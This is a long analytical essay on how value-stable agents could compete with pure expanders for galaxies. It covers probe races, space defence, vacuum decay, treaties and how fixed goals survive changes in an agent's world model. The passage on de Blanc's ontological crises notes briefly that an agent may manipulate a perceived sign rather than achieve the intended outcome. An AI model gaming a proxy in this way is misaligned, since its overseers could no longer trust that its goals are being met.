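Lost probes help slower rivals less. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that at 99% of light speed, only about one probe in 31 would survive dust on the way to the most distant galaxies. If each side sent 40 probes to each of those galaxies, the faster side would lose all 40 in about a quarter of cases, and a slower rival could then take the galaxy. But closer galaxies would nearly always go to the faster side, and Armstrong and Sandberg think they probably overestimated the dust.

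Chance cannot make up for a larger disadvantage. If the builder starts with 5% less energy than its rival and aims at the same targets, its probes travel about 0.09% more slowly and arrive 9 million years after the rival's over a distance of 10 billion light-years. Sandberg concludes that when two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the group with more resources wins everything by sending probes of the same mass to the same destinations and using its extra energy to make them faster.

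Differences in travel speed could greatly increase the losses from earlier in the race. If a clinic reduced the builder's holdings by only 5% while industry was growing, the builder could end up losing nearly every distant galaxy.

The poorer group could respond by sending fewer, faster probes to targets it keeps secret. If the richer group found out, it could reallocate its energy, so Sandberg expects secrecy and random choices to be important. Game theorists study a similar contest called the Colonel Blotto game. Two commanders secretly divide their troops among battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. When there are very many battlefields, a commander with 95% as many troops as the other can expect to win 47.5% of them.

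The result also changes if both groups can reach the highest speed at which a probe survives. More energy then can't make the probes faster, but either group can use it to send more of them and hope that one gets through first. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets. If each group's chance of winning a galaxy is proportional to the number of probes it sends, a group with 5% less energy than the other wins 5% fewer galaxies.

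| How the race works when the builder has 5% less energy | Builder's share | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Open plans, and energy limits speed | Almost nothing | Nearly 100% |
| Secret plans, and energy limits speed | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| Both sides travel at top speed and send many probes | 48.7% | 5% |
| Both sides agree to divide the targets in proportion to their energy | 48.7% | 5% |

The agreement in the last row uses the least energy to get that result, since neither side has to race. A pure expander would have reason to agree if it expected to win only about half the galaxies anyway. It would have much less reason if it could see that it had 5% more energy and that energy alone would decide the outcome. The builder should therefore seek an agreement early, before either side knows who will be ahead, and would need some way to hold the expander to it.

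The builder could also try to reach the point where both sides have equal technology and their probes travel at top speed. Gas in space limits a probe's speed because it hits a fast probe as a beam of high-energy particles and heats it. Sandberg estimates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed. A metre-long rod with a front of one square centimetre could go up to about 99.995%. Once both sides build the best possible probe, heat limits their speed, and the weight of a goal adds only slightly to the energy needed.

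### Burning stars and galaxies for speed

The fear that colonists will burn up vast resources for speed comes from an economic model in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). The model treats space as mostly empty, with scattered oases such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and a colony grows there, which then launches more seeds. Faster or tougher seeds take more resources to make, so the colony can launch fewer of them. Nobody enforces claims to empty oases, so each goes to the first seed that lands there.

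Suppose two seeds from a typical oasis at the frontier survive to start new colonies, so the number of colonies there doubles each generation. Some colonists could instead launch fewer, faster seeds, keep their own numbers steady, and pull ahead of everyone else to become the new frontier. The same argument applies to any growth that remains, so Hanson concludes that colonists at a stable frontier have turned all their potential growth into speed, and on average only one seed from each oasis survives.

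Toughness is valuable for similar reasons. If a seed faces the same risk of destruction in every light-year, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth no more than a million seeds that travel twice as far on average before being destroyed.

A colonist who spends anything on hospitals at such a frontier falls behind it. But the model predicts that colonists will leave some resources unused. As unoccupied oases become harder to find, seeds try to land at more kinds of oasis. However, each oasis has limited resources and some seeds always die on the way, so colonists never accept growth below a certain rate, and some oases stay unoccupied. Hanson predicts large quiet regions with "vast unused resources", which would suit an agent willing to stay behind and use them slowly. The colonists in his model would rather hurry after the frontier because they value being close to it.

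Hanson's result also requires enough generations for selection to determine how colonists at the frontier behave. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, one solar system sends probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and replicators reach nearly every star within two or three generations. That gives faster types of colonist little opportunity to evolve. But a pure expander that is present from the start does not need to evolve, so the builder still has to match its speed.

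How much speed could it buy by burning a star? Sandberg considers a civilisation that can convert mass entirely into energy. If it makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and burns the rest to launch them, their speed is:

v = c × √(1 − f²)

A civilisation that burns half its mass can launch the other half at 87% of light speed. To reach 99%, it would have to burn 86% of its mass, and to reach 99.9%, more than 95%. That is a serious loss for anyone who wants to move most of a star's mass, but a probe that builds what it needs on arrival weighs almost nothing compared with a star.

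By the same formulas, making Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes 1% faster, from 99% to 99.995% of light speed, would take about 100 times the launch mass per probe, mostly for braking, and about 16 times the kinetic energy per kilogram. If the heavier probes stayed thin and no more of them hit dust, the whole launch would use about four months of the Sun's captured output instead of 2.3 hours. That is still a tiny fraction of the energy available from one star, and a far smaller fraction of a galaxy's.

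This makes Carlsmith's locusts, which burn a galaxy to travel 1% faster towards the next, seem less realistic. If they already travel at 99% of light speed, they can gain that 1% by burning a tiny fraction of one star. They are then almost at light speed, so burning the rest of the galaxy would make them barely any faster.

The gain would still be valuable because, over 10 billion light-years, a probe would arrive 100 million years earlier, which would decide nearly every contest between rivals from the same star. The builder would have to spend its four months of sunlight too.

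Sandberg's comparison of extra probes to lottery tickets gives a better reason to burn a galaxy. An expander already travelling at top speed could turn everything it owned into extra probes, each with another chance of claiming a galaxy. Suppose that an expander and a builder hold one galaxy each, 10,000 remain unclaimed, and each side's chance of winning any one of these is proportional to how much it burns. If the expander burns its whole galaxy, the builder should do the same, because it would then win half of the unclaimed galaxies on average.

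Later, each side might hold 100 galaxies with only 100 left to claim. If the expander burns all its galaxies, the builder could do the same and finish with about 50. But if the builder burns nothing, it keeps its 100 and the expander finishes with the last 100, so the tax is zero even though the builder gave up the final part of the race. This supports Shulman's point that patient agents would stop burning resources before the end, as long as they can keep what they have taken.

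Sandberg concludes that fast settlement need not waste a significant share of resources, but he warns that early conflict could waste a great deal, because nobody can enforce rules across the distances involved. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson likewise expects colonists' behaviour to depend on how strongly people coordinate during a crucial era. Any agreement against waste would have to be in place before probes left.

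### Starting late

An agent that wants to think carefully about its values may launch later than one that does not. If it has no rival, it loses very little by waiting. Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and a delay of 100 million years about 2%. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success, or the quality of what people did in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, therefore rejects "a grand strategy of haste".

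With a rival, the loss depends on how the delay compares with the distance between them. Near light speed, a one-year delay removes one light-year from the builder's head start in every direction. If both sides travel at the same speed and the first to arrive keeps each galaxy, the losses are:

| Delay | Galaxies lost to the expansion of space | Tax with a rival 10 light-years away | Tax with a rival 2.5 million light-years away |
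|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00000002% | 18% | 0.00008% |
| 10 years | 0.0000002% | 100% | 0.0008% |
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 100% | 0.08% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 100% | 57% |

An agent that delayed by a few hours could lose nearly everything to a rival from the same solar system. Ord's reassurance therefore applies only to a civilisation that is alone, or whose members have all agreed to wait. If everyone agreed to wait 1,000 years, they would together lose only one galaxy in 5 million. Without an agreement, an agent that stopped to reflect for 1,000 years would lose its whole share to a neighbour that did not.

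A probe can sometimes arrive sooner by launching later at a higher speed. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion is worth waiting a year for. If a rival leaves at 99% of light speed, a probe launched 1,000 years later could still be first to reach a galaxy 10 billion light-years away by travelling just over one part in 10 million faster. It could not catch up within the Milky Way, because even light would have to travel about 99,000 light-years to close the gap. If the rival already travels at the highest speed a probe can survive, a later probe can never catch up.

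Gathering resources before leaving can also help. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends its probes straight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years by the direct route. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. It has to gather resources for at least 7 years, but no more than 40. Sandberg points out that the richer group made a serious mistake, since it could have done the same. A pure expander would probably not make that mistake.

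In Hanson's model, too, colonists generally do not leave an oasis until growth there has started to slow. An agent might therefore have time to reflect while everyone is still building up industry at home. The danger is that it will still be undecided when its rivals are ready to leave.

At that point the builder could launch its probes and keep thinking. The probes could settle distant galaxies and wait for instructions about what to do there. A radio message sent 1,000 years after a probe left at 99% of light speed would overtake it after about 99,000 light-years, long before it reached most galaxies. A message sent after a million years of reflection would still reach the probe before it had gone 100 million light-years. So the builder would lose almost nothing by thinking slowly about how to use its galaxies, but it would have to decide before launch whether sending the probes was right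 at all.

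## Holding resources against rivals that want only to grow

When no unclaimed galaxies remain, the hospital builder can start building. A pure expander still wants more, and it can get more only by taking it from somebody. The builder therefore has to guard what it holds, which uses resources that could have gone to hospitals. Defense could take a negligible or ruinous share of its resources, depending on how hard it is to capture a defended star or galaxy and on whether the two sides can agree not to fight.

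### Arms races that a treaty can stop

Two countries that fear each other may both build large arsenals, although both would rather keep small ones and spend the money elsewhere. Carlsmith is optimistic that rivals can avoid much of this waste by committing to stop it, and he hopes better technology will make such commitments easier to trust.

Carlsmith is much less hopeful about his locusts, which love building weapons. If they might invade and a small defence could not stop them, the builder has to arm itself too. He thinks there is some virtue in refusing to join a race that everyone would like to stop, but none in cooperating with a predator, such as a leopard, that will not cooperate in return.

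Whether a treaty is possible depends on what the rival wants. An expander that values burning fuel and making weapons for their own sake gains nothing by stopping, but one that wants to own as much as possible should want to avoid the losses of war, just as the builder does. Suppose a war between two equal sides would destroy 30% of everything and give the winner the rest. Each side would expect to end up with 35%, so both would do better under any division that gave each of them between 35% and 65%. The expander would sign such a treaty but would break it as soon as it could gain by doing so. The builder would therefore still need enough arms to make sure that the expander could never gain by breaking it.

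### How hard it is to take a defended galaxy

A conflict is defence-dominant if holding resources takes much less effort than seizing them. In a comment under the transcript of Carlsmith's talk, one reader guessed that there is about an 80% chance that space conflict is mostly defence-dominant, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy about 20% of the future's value. The commenter's main reason was that things in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever reaches resources first can protect them with a small fraction of the effort an attacker would need.

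The step from 80% to 20% assumes that expanders take nothing if defence is easy and everything if it is hard. But if attacking is easy, the builder can attack too. A builder as ruthless as its rival would have an even chance of winning, so its tax would be zero on average, though the war might destroy a lot. A builder that refused to strike first could lose nearly everything. The 20% estimate therefore fits peaceful agents better than ruthless ones.

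Beren Millidge makes a longer case for the defender in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He imagines a war between two civilisations that each control all the mass and energy of their own galaxy. Both have the best possible technology, but neither can exceed the speed of light. The attacker's main weapons are lasers, fast projectiles and invasion ships. Millidge concludes that defence has a fairly strong advantage if both sides are equally capable and paranoid.

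A laser gives no warning, because nothing can arrive before the beam does. But the careers organisation 80,000 Hours compares firing one at a civilisation that has spread out and moves at random to looking for a needle in a haystack the size of a galaxy. A broader beam would hit more targets but would soon be too weak to do serious damage. The attacker also has to aim using old light. To be somewhere else when the beam arrives, a target needs to change its speed, in a direction the attacker cannot predict, by about this much:

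change of speed = width of target ÷ time light takes to go there and back

A structure as wide as the Earth and 10 light-years from the attacker can dodge by changing its velocity by 2 centimetres a second. If the attacker is one light-hour away, in the same solar system, the structure must change its velocity by 1.8 kilometres a second, which would be very hard for something that size.

The commenter who favoured defence acknowledged a related problem as a major counterargument, which is that the most efficient large structures in space may be easy targets because they cannot dodge fast enough. Small solar collectors can dodge more easily, but they have to stay near their star, which follows a predictable path. An attacker with enough energy could strike the whole region around the star without aiming at any single collector. If the builder had to use a safer design that captured only half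 the star's output, it would lose the other half to defence even if nobody ever attacked.

Invasion takes a lot of energy because the ships have to stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that they cannot count on anything at the destination to slow them down, so they must carry braking fuel, which the attacker also has to accelerate. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, landing a 30-gram replicator in an empty galaxy takes about 1,000 times the energy in the replicator's mass at 99% of light speed, and about 330,000 times at 80%, where the braking rocket is much heavier. The defenders already have their mass and energy where they need them. Such a replicator can conquer an empty galaxy because nothing stops it from multiplying, but defenders might destroy it before it made its first copy.

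Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, expects attackers to have the advantage in conflicts between star systems. Stone points out that countries took thousands of years to build, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Stone assumes that destructive power will overcome every defence at the limits of technology.

This argument works better for destruction than for conquest, since an attacker that wants factories gains little by bombing them. But the difference may be smaller in space than on Earth. If an expander destroyed everything the builder had made around a star, the star and most of the matter would remain, and the expander could send replicators to claim them.

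Millidge's argument is also about galaxies, which are usually millions of light-years apart. Rivals on the same planet would have minutes of warning and little room to spread out, so his conclusion gives no reassurance about the period before anyone leaves the planet.

### Calculating the defence tax

Let V be everything a star system can produce over the rest of its life, and let d be the share of V that the builder spends defending it. Let k be the amount an attacker has to spend to overcome each unit of defence. The attacker then has to spend k × d × V to take the system.

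An attacker that counts the cost will stay away if taking the system costs more than the system is worth. The builder can make sure of this by spending slightly more than:

d = 1/k

If k is 1,000, the defence tax is 0.1%. This holds however many systems the attacker owns, because even a large attacker would lose more than it gained by attacking.

Some expanders would not count the cost. They might enjoy fighting, or want territory and have no other use for what their systems produce. Such an expander could use the entire output of N systems to capture one, and the builder would need to spend at least:

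d = N/k

| Systems that the attacker pools | Defence tax if k is 10 | If k is 1,000 | If k is 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | Cannot hold out | 10% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | Cannot hold out | Cannot hold out | 1% |

An attacker that pooled the resources of a galaxy of 100 billion stars could overwhelm a lone system in any of these cases, so the builder would have to pool its resources too. If M of its systems can defend one another, each needs to spend only N/(kM). If M equals N, the tax is 1/k again.

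Help is useful only if it arrives in time. The defenders can see an attack leave, but the attackers follow close behind the light that carries the news:

warning in years = distance in light-years × (speed of light ÷ speed of attack − 1)

An attack at 99% of light speed from 10 light-years away gives about five weeks' warning, which is too short for help to come from another star. An attack at the same speed from the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, gives about 25,000 years, so stars across much of the Milky Way could send help. At 99.99% of light speed, the warning from Andromeda falls to 250 years. So pooling defences is more dangerous between neighbouring stars than between galaxies, unless the attacker is extremely fast or uses lasers. The builder would need most of its defences in place before an attack of either kind.

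The timing of the spending also matters. A builder that spends 1% of its output on guarding after growth has ended loses 1%, but if it spent 1% of its income on guarding throughout the race to the Sun's output, it would lose 26% if the expander spent nothing on guarding. An expander might manage without guards if its only rivals were too peaceful to attack it.

A very patient agent must also guard its resources for a long time, which could use up much of them. Suppose that guarding a store of matter uses up one trillionth of what remains each year. An agent that waited 270 billion years for the sky to cool would lose 24% of its matter, and one that waited 1.4 trillion years would lose 75%. The expansion of space will eventually cut off distant rivals, but rivals in the same cluster of galaxies would remain. Since it is doubtful that waiting brings much benefit, an agent with dangerous neighbours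 should probably use its resources sooner.

### A weapon that leaves nothing to capture

In these calculations, an attacker needs large resources to do large damage, but vacuum decay might let an attacker with few resources ruin everything. Physicists do not know whether empty space is already in its most stable state. If it is not, concentrating enough energy in a tiny region might start a bubble of more stable vacuum, which would grow at about the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Stone notes that this is extremely unlikely to happen spontaneously, but worries that somebody might cause it.

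Stone guesses that there is a 50% chance that the laws of physics allow vacuum decay. The commenter who thought defence would probably dominate guessed, based on reports from well-informed people, that there was about a 40% chance that agents in our universe could trigger it.

Another reader thought it contradictory to believe in both defence dominance and vacuum decay. The commenter replied that defence dominance is about whether others can take resources, whereas vacuum decay would destroy them. The tax doesn't measure this risk either, because it compares the builder's holdings with the expander's and could be zero even if a vacuum decay bubble left both with nothing.

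A pure expander has no obvious reason to start a bubble that would destroy its own holdings. Stone thinks the most likely motive is a wish to end suffering across a galaxy. Another participant in the discussion under Carlsmith's talk imagined a selfish motive. An agent that wants to use its resources quickly might start a decay inside its own territory, so that the part not yet destroyed would be worth little to patient rivals, who would then be less inclined to fight over it.

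Stone argues that even if each star system is very unlikely to cause such a disaster, one of them eventually will. If each of n systems has a small chance p of causing it in any year, then over T years:

chance that no system causes it = e^(−pnT)

For a galaxy of 100 billion settled stars to have a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, p has to be below 10⁻²², or one in ten billion trillion.

The formula assumes that the systems act independently and that the risk never falls. Both assumptions are doubtful for value-stable agents. If one agent's copies run every system and none of them wants a catastrophe, extra systems add little risk, although a fault shared by all the copies could still be fatal. The total risk may also stay small forever if the yearly risk falls fast enough. A civilisation whose risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century has only about a 13% chance of disaster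 over all future time. Stone accepts that our descendants might become wise enough to bring the risk to zero. But the calculation shows that a galaxy full of independent actors needs either extremely reliable inhabitants or somebody to watch them.

### Treaties, trade and threats

Two value-stable agents with different goals have good reason to make peace, because both want to use their resources for something other than weapons. If each uses 10% of its output to guard against the other, a treaty that removes the need lets each put 11% more into its own goals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that superintelligent AI could make iron-clad contracts that even parties who don't trust each other could rely on. AI delegates could also search for good bargains with very little effort.

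Besides preventing wars, trade could help groups with different goals get more of what they want. Suppose most people want an ordinary sort of utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible and does not care where. Forethought points out that if the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, both can get nearly everything they want. A builder tied to the Earth could therefore give up distant galaxies, which hardly matter to it, in return for guaranteed safety at home. Groups can also gain from trade if they differ in how patient they are or how they feel about risk.

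Forethought expects much smaller gains when both sides are patient and value each additional galaxy as much as the last. If one wants as many hospitals as possible and the other as many paperclips, neither has resources it would barely miss. They could gain by building something that served both goals, but the best hospitals are unlikely to be the best stores of paperclips. Even similar goals may not help. Two groups that care about worship but have different gods can find less to trade with each other than with a group that cares about nature. This matters because the argument that agents can protect their values by expanding first is strongest for patient agents that want as much as possible. Peace would let them keep the resources they would have put into weapons, but trade would add little to their shares.

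The same ability to make binding promises could make threats more dangerous. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who does not care about animals, and Bob, who does. Alice can promise to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Bob must then give up the resources or risk her carrying out the threat. Forethought warns that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

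Threats that extortionists carry out could be even worse. Suppose that, by Bob's values, a given amount of resources can do ten times as much harm as good. If extortionists used 1% of all resources to carry out their threats, the harm would cancel about a tenth of the good that the other 99% could do. If they used about 9%, the harm would cancel all the good that the remaining resources could do.

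A pure expander would be hard to threaten in return, because it cares only about its holdings. The builder might do better to prove in advance that it never gives in to extortion, so that extortionists have little reason to threaten it. Fixed goals could make this policy more credible, as they could other promises. But an extortionist might misjudge the builder, or commit to a threat before the builder commits to refusing, and then carry it out even though that benefits nobody. Forethought is not sure that a legal system able to prevent such threats would be stable, or that all parties would agree to one.

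### Stopping pure expanders before they grow

Carlsmith concludes that at least the best futures would require doing a lot to prevent or restrain competition from locust-like rivals. People might ban the creation of agents with such values, or limit settlement, reproduction, technological progress or the build-up of arms. He finds the power this would take frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

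Carlsmith warns that people who call for more control tend to picture the version they would like best, and may get a much worse one. It could be totalitarian or incompetent, or it could end growth, experiment and discovery. He also doubts whether such control is possible. The rulers would need great foresight and would have to manage conflict and changing values among themselves. There may also be no clear line between permitted and forbidden goals, because an agent can gain an advantage by coming to value growth slightly more for its own sake. A civilisation that restrained itself might later lose to aliens that had not, though Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for this to matter much.

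How much control would be justified depends partly on how bad a world of pure expanders would be. Carlsmith thinks it might be less bleak than people assume. Successful expanders would probably have to be highly intelligent, and if any intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would contain plenty of consciousness. It might also contain a changing variety of creatures, as nature does. But he would not risk unrestrained competition, because he finds it plausible that such a world would be really bad.

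If defence is easy, an agent that wants only to keep its own share can tolerate expanders elsewhere. Aviel Parrack, replying to Stone, used to find it reassuring that a civilisation could scatter small hidden outposts between the stars, because expanders would not bother to search for them all. Parrack now thinks that survival is not enough, because strong defences would also protect a civilisation that tortured its inhabitants forever, and nobody could invade to stop it. People who care about suffering everywhere therefore have a reason to want strong government in space, even if they could easily hold their own territory.

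Stone's plan shows how much such a government might need. It would have to spread with the settlers or ahead of them and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would have to know every route to a galaxy-wide catastrophe or astronomical suffering, detect any activity that might lead there, be able to stop it, and bring any new alien civilisations into the system. Stone admits that some of these requirements practically describe God and that the whole scheme sounds authoritarian, but would still ban interstellar travel until somebody solves the problem. Parrack hopes for a milder version, in which the power to use force belongs to AI systems whose good character people can verify, and which interfere as little as possible and answer to those they govern.

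The builder may need much less than this. If a star system is easy to hold, the most dangerous expanders are those that exist before the first probes leave, when all the competitors still live close together. A ban on creating them would need to cover only one solar system, perhaps for a few centuries, so it would be far easier to enforce than a law for whole galaxies. An expander that appeared later inside somebody's territory would mainly be a problem for the owner of that territory. But if one person at a distant star could start a vacuum decay, even a secure owner would need to know what everyone within reach was doing. How much power a government needs may therefore depend on physics that nobody yet understands.

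## Whether old goals still mean something when the resources are spent

Even if growth has ended, no rival threatens the hospital builder, and every copy still stores its goal exactly, what it builds could be worth little to the people who wrote the goal. The builder's understanding of the world may have changed so much that it cannot tell what counts as a patient. Those people may also have been wrong about what was worth wanting, and the builder would have preserved their error. Or nobody may be ill any more, so the hospitals would have no patients.

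### When the builder's picture of the world changes

An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that make up its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an ontological crisis, which begins when an agent adopts a better model but its goal still refers to things in the old one. De Blanc imagines an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer knows which states it wants.

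Its makers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, because the range of possible perceptions stays the same when the model changes. But a perception is only a sign of the outcome they wanted, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the sign than to bring about the outcome.

De Blanc explores translating the goal instead. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It wants to stand at the right end, so it assigns that square a value of 1 and the others a value of 0. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares.

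A computer program looks for two maps, one that matches each new square with an old one and one that goes the other way. Where a match is uncertain, the map uses probabilities. To test the maps, the program starts from a new square, finds the matching old square, uses the old model to predict the result of a step, and translates that prediction back. The maps are good if the translated prediction is close to what the new model predicts directly. The program also compares what the agent would see, and runs the same tests in the opposite direction. It starts with random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total mismatch.

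The worth of a new square is then the average worth of the old squares that match it. The table shows the best result of ten runs. It also shows how the same map would affect a different goal, which is to stand on the second square from the left.

| New square | Matching old square | Worth if the goal is the right end | Worth if the goal is the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
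| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end survives intact because the agent can see when it is there. The other goal becomes less precise because the middle squares all look alike, so the agent now gives half credit to a square that the original goal did not include.

Repeated translation makes the blurring worse. If an agent translated the second goal into the new model and back five times, always starting from its latest version, it would value the correct old square at about 0.57 and the one next to it at about 0.40. The builder should therefore translate from the original goal every time, which means storing the original model of the world as well as the goal. De Blanc suggests a similar approach: before anyone switches the agent on, programmers state the goal in a model they understand, and a program translates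 it into every other model the agent might adopt. This works only if the models the programmers thought of include the true one.

He presents the method as a first attempt. It needs a fixed set of sensors and actions, and takes too much computation for large models. It also matches states only by what the agent can do and see, which may not be what the people who wrote the goal cared about. In a conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Katja Grace says it would be bad if something that made a number go up, without experiencing anything, replaced beings who enjoy their lives. If unconscious replicas of patients behaved exactly like real patients, this kind of translation could treat the two as the same.

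A pure expander has less trouble here. If it misunderstands what a resource is, it grows more slowly and has a reason to find out why. Competing for resources doesn't test the builder's idea of a hospital, so the builder might discover a misunderstanding only when it starts building, or never.

### Mistakes and missing patients

As the builder learns more, it will correct mistakes about means made by the people who set its goal, so it will drop bloodletting once it learns that the treatment does not work. But if those people made rooms for bloodletting part of the terminal goal, the builder will put those rooms in every galaxy.

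Moral mistakes are harder to correct because they may concern the goal itself. Carlsmith describes a traditional view on which Aristotle would have given up his defence of slavery if someone had explained to him why it is wrong. If so, Aristotle would have acted against what he would have wanted on reflection if he had stopped later generations from abolishing slavery. A value-stable agent he built would have kept making the same mistake.

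A goal can also outlast its beneficiaries. If medicine ends disease, a goal of building hospitals has no point, although a goal of keeping people healthy still might. The people who set the goal could try to avoid this by stating it more abstractly. Robin Hanson gives a musical example in the same conversation. Someone might accept the loss of a favourite song as long as hip hop survives, the loss of hip hop as long as music survives, or even the loss of music as long as people enjoy something equally complex and skilful. It bothers him that there is no principle for deciding where to stop, and he finds that he can learn little from his past choices about choices so remote.

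Grace answers that people have reason to preserve whatever they value. That is true, but the people who write down an AI's goals still have to decide what to write. A narrow goal may no longer apply to anything by the time the resources are spent, while a very broad one such as "good lives" leaves most of the decision to whoever interprets it.

### A stated goal, a process or later orders

Shulman suggested that probes could carry a description of what to make or obey orders that travel behind the frontier. A third option is to give them a procedure for working out what their makers would want after more thought.

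| Design | What has to stay fixed | What may change | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fully stated goal | The text, and the concepts needed to read it | Plans, skills and knowledge | The authors' mistakes become permanent, or somebody tampers with the translation |
| A process of reflection to run later | The procedure, and a record of the people whose values it starts from | The goal itself | The procedure is biased, or somebody manipulates it while it runs |
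| Orders from behind the frontier | A test for genuine orders, and the probes' willingness to obey them | Whatever the senders want | The senders' values drift, somebody seizes the transmitter, or no orders come |

A fully stated goal is the hardest of these to capture after launch, because the probe will not change it in response to arguments. For the same reason, nobody can correct a mistake in the goal.

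Sending orders after launch is the most flexible option. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes small spacecraft that build an industrial base on arrival, including an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions. By Ord's figures, the senders could spend roughly three billion years deciding what to say and still get a message to the furthest galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could settle.

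But the probes then depend on what happens at home. A cryptographic signature could stop outsiders from forging orders, but the probes would still obey anyone who held the signing key, including a thief or a dictator who had legally inherited it. One coup on one planet could therefore redirect billions of galaxies. The probes also need instructions in case no message ever comes. Waiting forever would waste all the resources, and the alternative is a default, which would have to be either a stated goal or a process of reflection.

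### Different reflections, different answers

A process of reflection seems to avoid both problems, because it can correct mistakes without relying on a government to last for millions of years. Carlsmith has examined the closely related theory that something is valuable to a person if an ideal version of that person would value it. His doubts about the theory also apply to designing a probe around a process of reflection.

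Carlsmith, like Finnveden and colleagues, doubts that people store their goals separately from the rest of their thinking. If an engineer could add knowledge and intelligence to a person without changing the person's goals, the idealizing procedure would be easy to design. Nobody can test the procedure against a known answer either, because on the theory Carlsmith examines, the right answer is whatever the ideal person ends up valuing.

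He imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants a world full of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, which it says are probably not conscious. It cannot explain why this is good in terms he would understand, but it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may see something precious that he cannot, or it may have lost touch with everything he cares about.

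Smaller cases are just as hard to decide. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist would call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards would believe it had shown her the truth. It is unclear whether her ideal self should read it. The order in which she reads books might also matter, if one that would persuade her early on would not persuade her later.

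Carlsmith considers several ways to choose the right procedure and finds problems with all of them. Knowing every relevant fact does not settle which of two conflicting wishes should win. People who use the procedure they like best now cannot discover that they were wrong to like it, and many people are undecided. Asking their ideal selves to choose is circular, like using the best voting system to vote on which voting system is best. A brainwashed person might also approve of the process that brainwashed them, so approving of a procedure afterwards is weak evidence that it was the right one.

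He does not conclude that reflection is useless. Different procedures might still agree on a lot. For example, he thinks few of his plausible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Where the procedures disagree, he suspects people have to create their values by choosing, because there is no answer to discover. Reflection therefore postpones less of the decision than it seems to, because the makers of a probe partly choose the result when they choose the procedure, even if they leave most of the thinking until later.

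Wei Dai doubts that people are ready to make that choice. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he argues that humans are too easily misled by flattery and plausible arguments, care too much about status, and do not realise how bad they are at philosophy. He would rather protect the conditions in which people have slowly made moral progress, and keep anyone from gaining the power to end it. Ord replied that he largely agrees, and that he would be cautious about formalising this messy process because that could increase the chance of getting stuck. A probe with a written procedure would face the same risk.

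### Whether descendants should choose for themselves

All these designs give people alive at the launch some say over what happens billions of years later. One reader of Shulman's post called this bizarre and thought that people now should concentrate on keeping life going, because their descendants will be much better placed to know what they want.

In conversations that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson similarly says that more control over future values seems neither feasible nor fair. Parents raise children to be like them but also let them choose some things. He expects that the results would have been poor if people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like, or had thought for 20 years before building any, because people learn many things only by doing them. He also expects AI descendants to inherit many human concerns and carry on human arguments, so he does not expect change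 to erase everything. In his 2025 essay, Hanson adds that the usual argument for fearing AI values, that training does not let anyone predict what a mind will want later, would apply equally to any human descendants who changed.

Hanson (2021) also opposes putting off the decision. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, he rejects the long reflection, a proposal by several philosophers that humanity spend between a few centuries and a million years working out what is valuable before it reshapes the universe. According to the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small, correlated choices add up to irreversible change within decades, so only something like a world government could prevent it for centuries. He also argues that people would get used to a static world and come to admire it, and that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small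 group could prolong it forever. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the further worry that holding back physical progress could damage people's reasoning and their ability to make moral progress.

These are good objections to freezing present opinions or present society, but weaker reasons to let values drift. Modern people are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix the values of all later generations, but Carlsmith points out that almost anyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. Beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had stopped their creation. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks, after reflection, would have been glad of how values changed. Hanson believes that most change comes from competition and circumstance and very little from reasoning. If he is right, there is not much reason to expect the changes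 to pass that test.

Descendants will certainly know more facts, and they will know what they themselves want, but they may not want anything their ancestors would have cared about. Carlsmith distinguishes between influencing which people come to exist and brainwashing people who already exist, and he would leave room for moral progress. So one could try to prevent the worst changes in values without deciding about the others.

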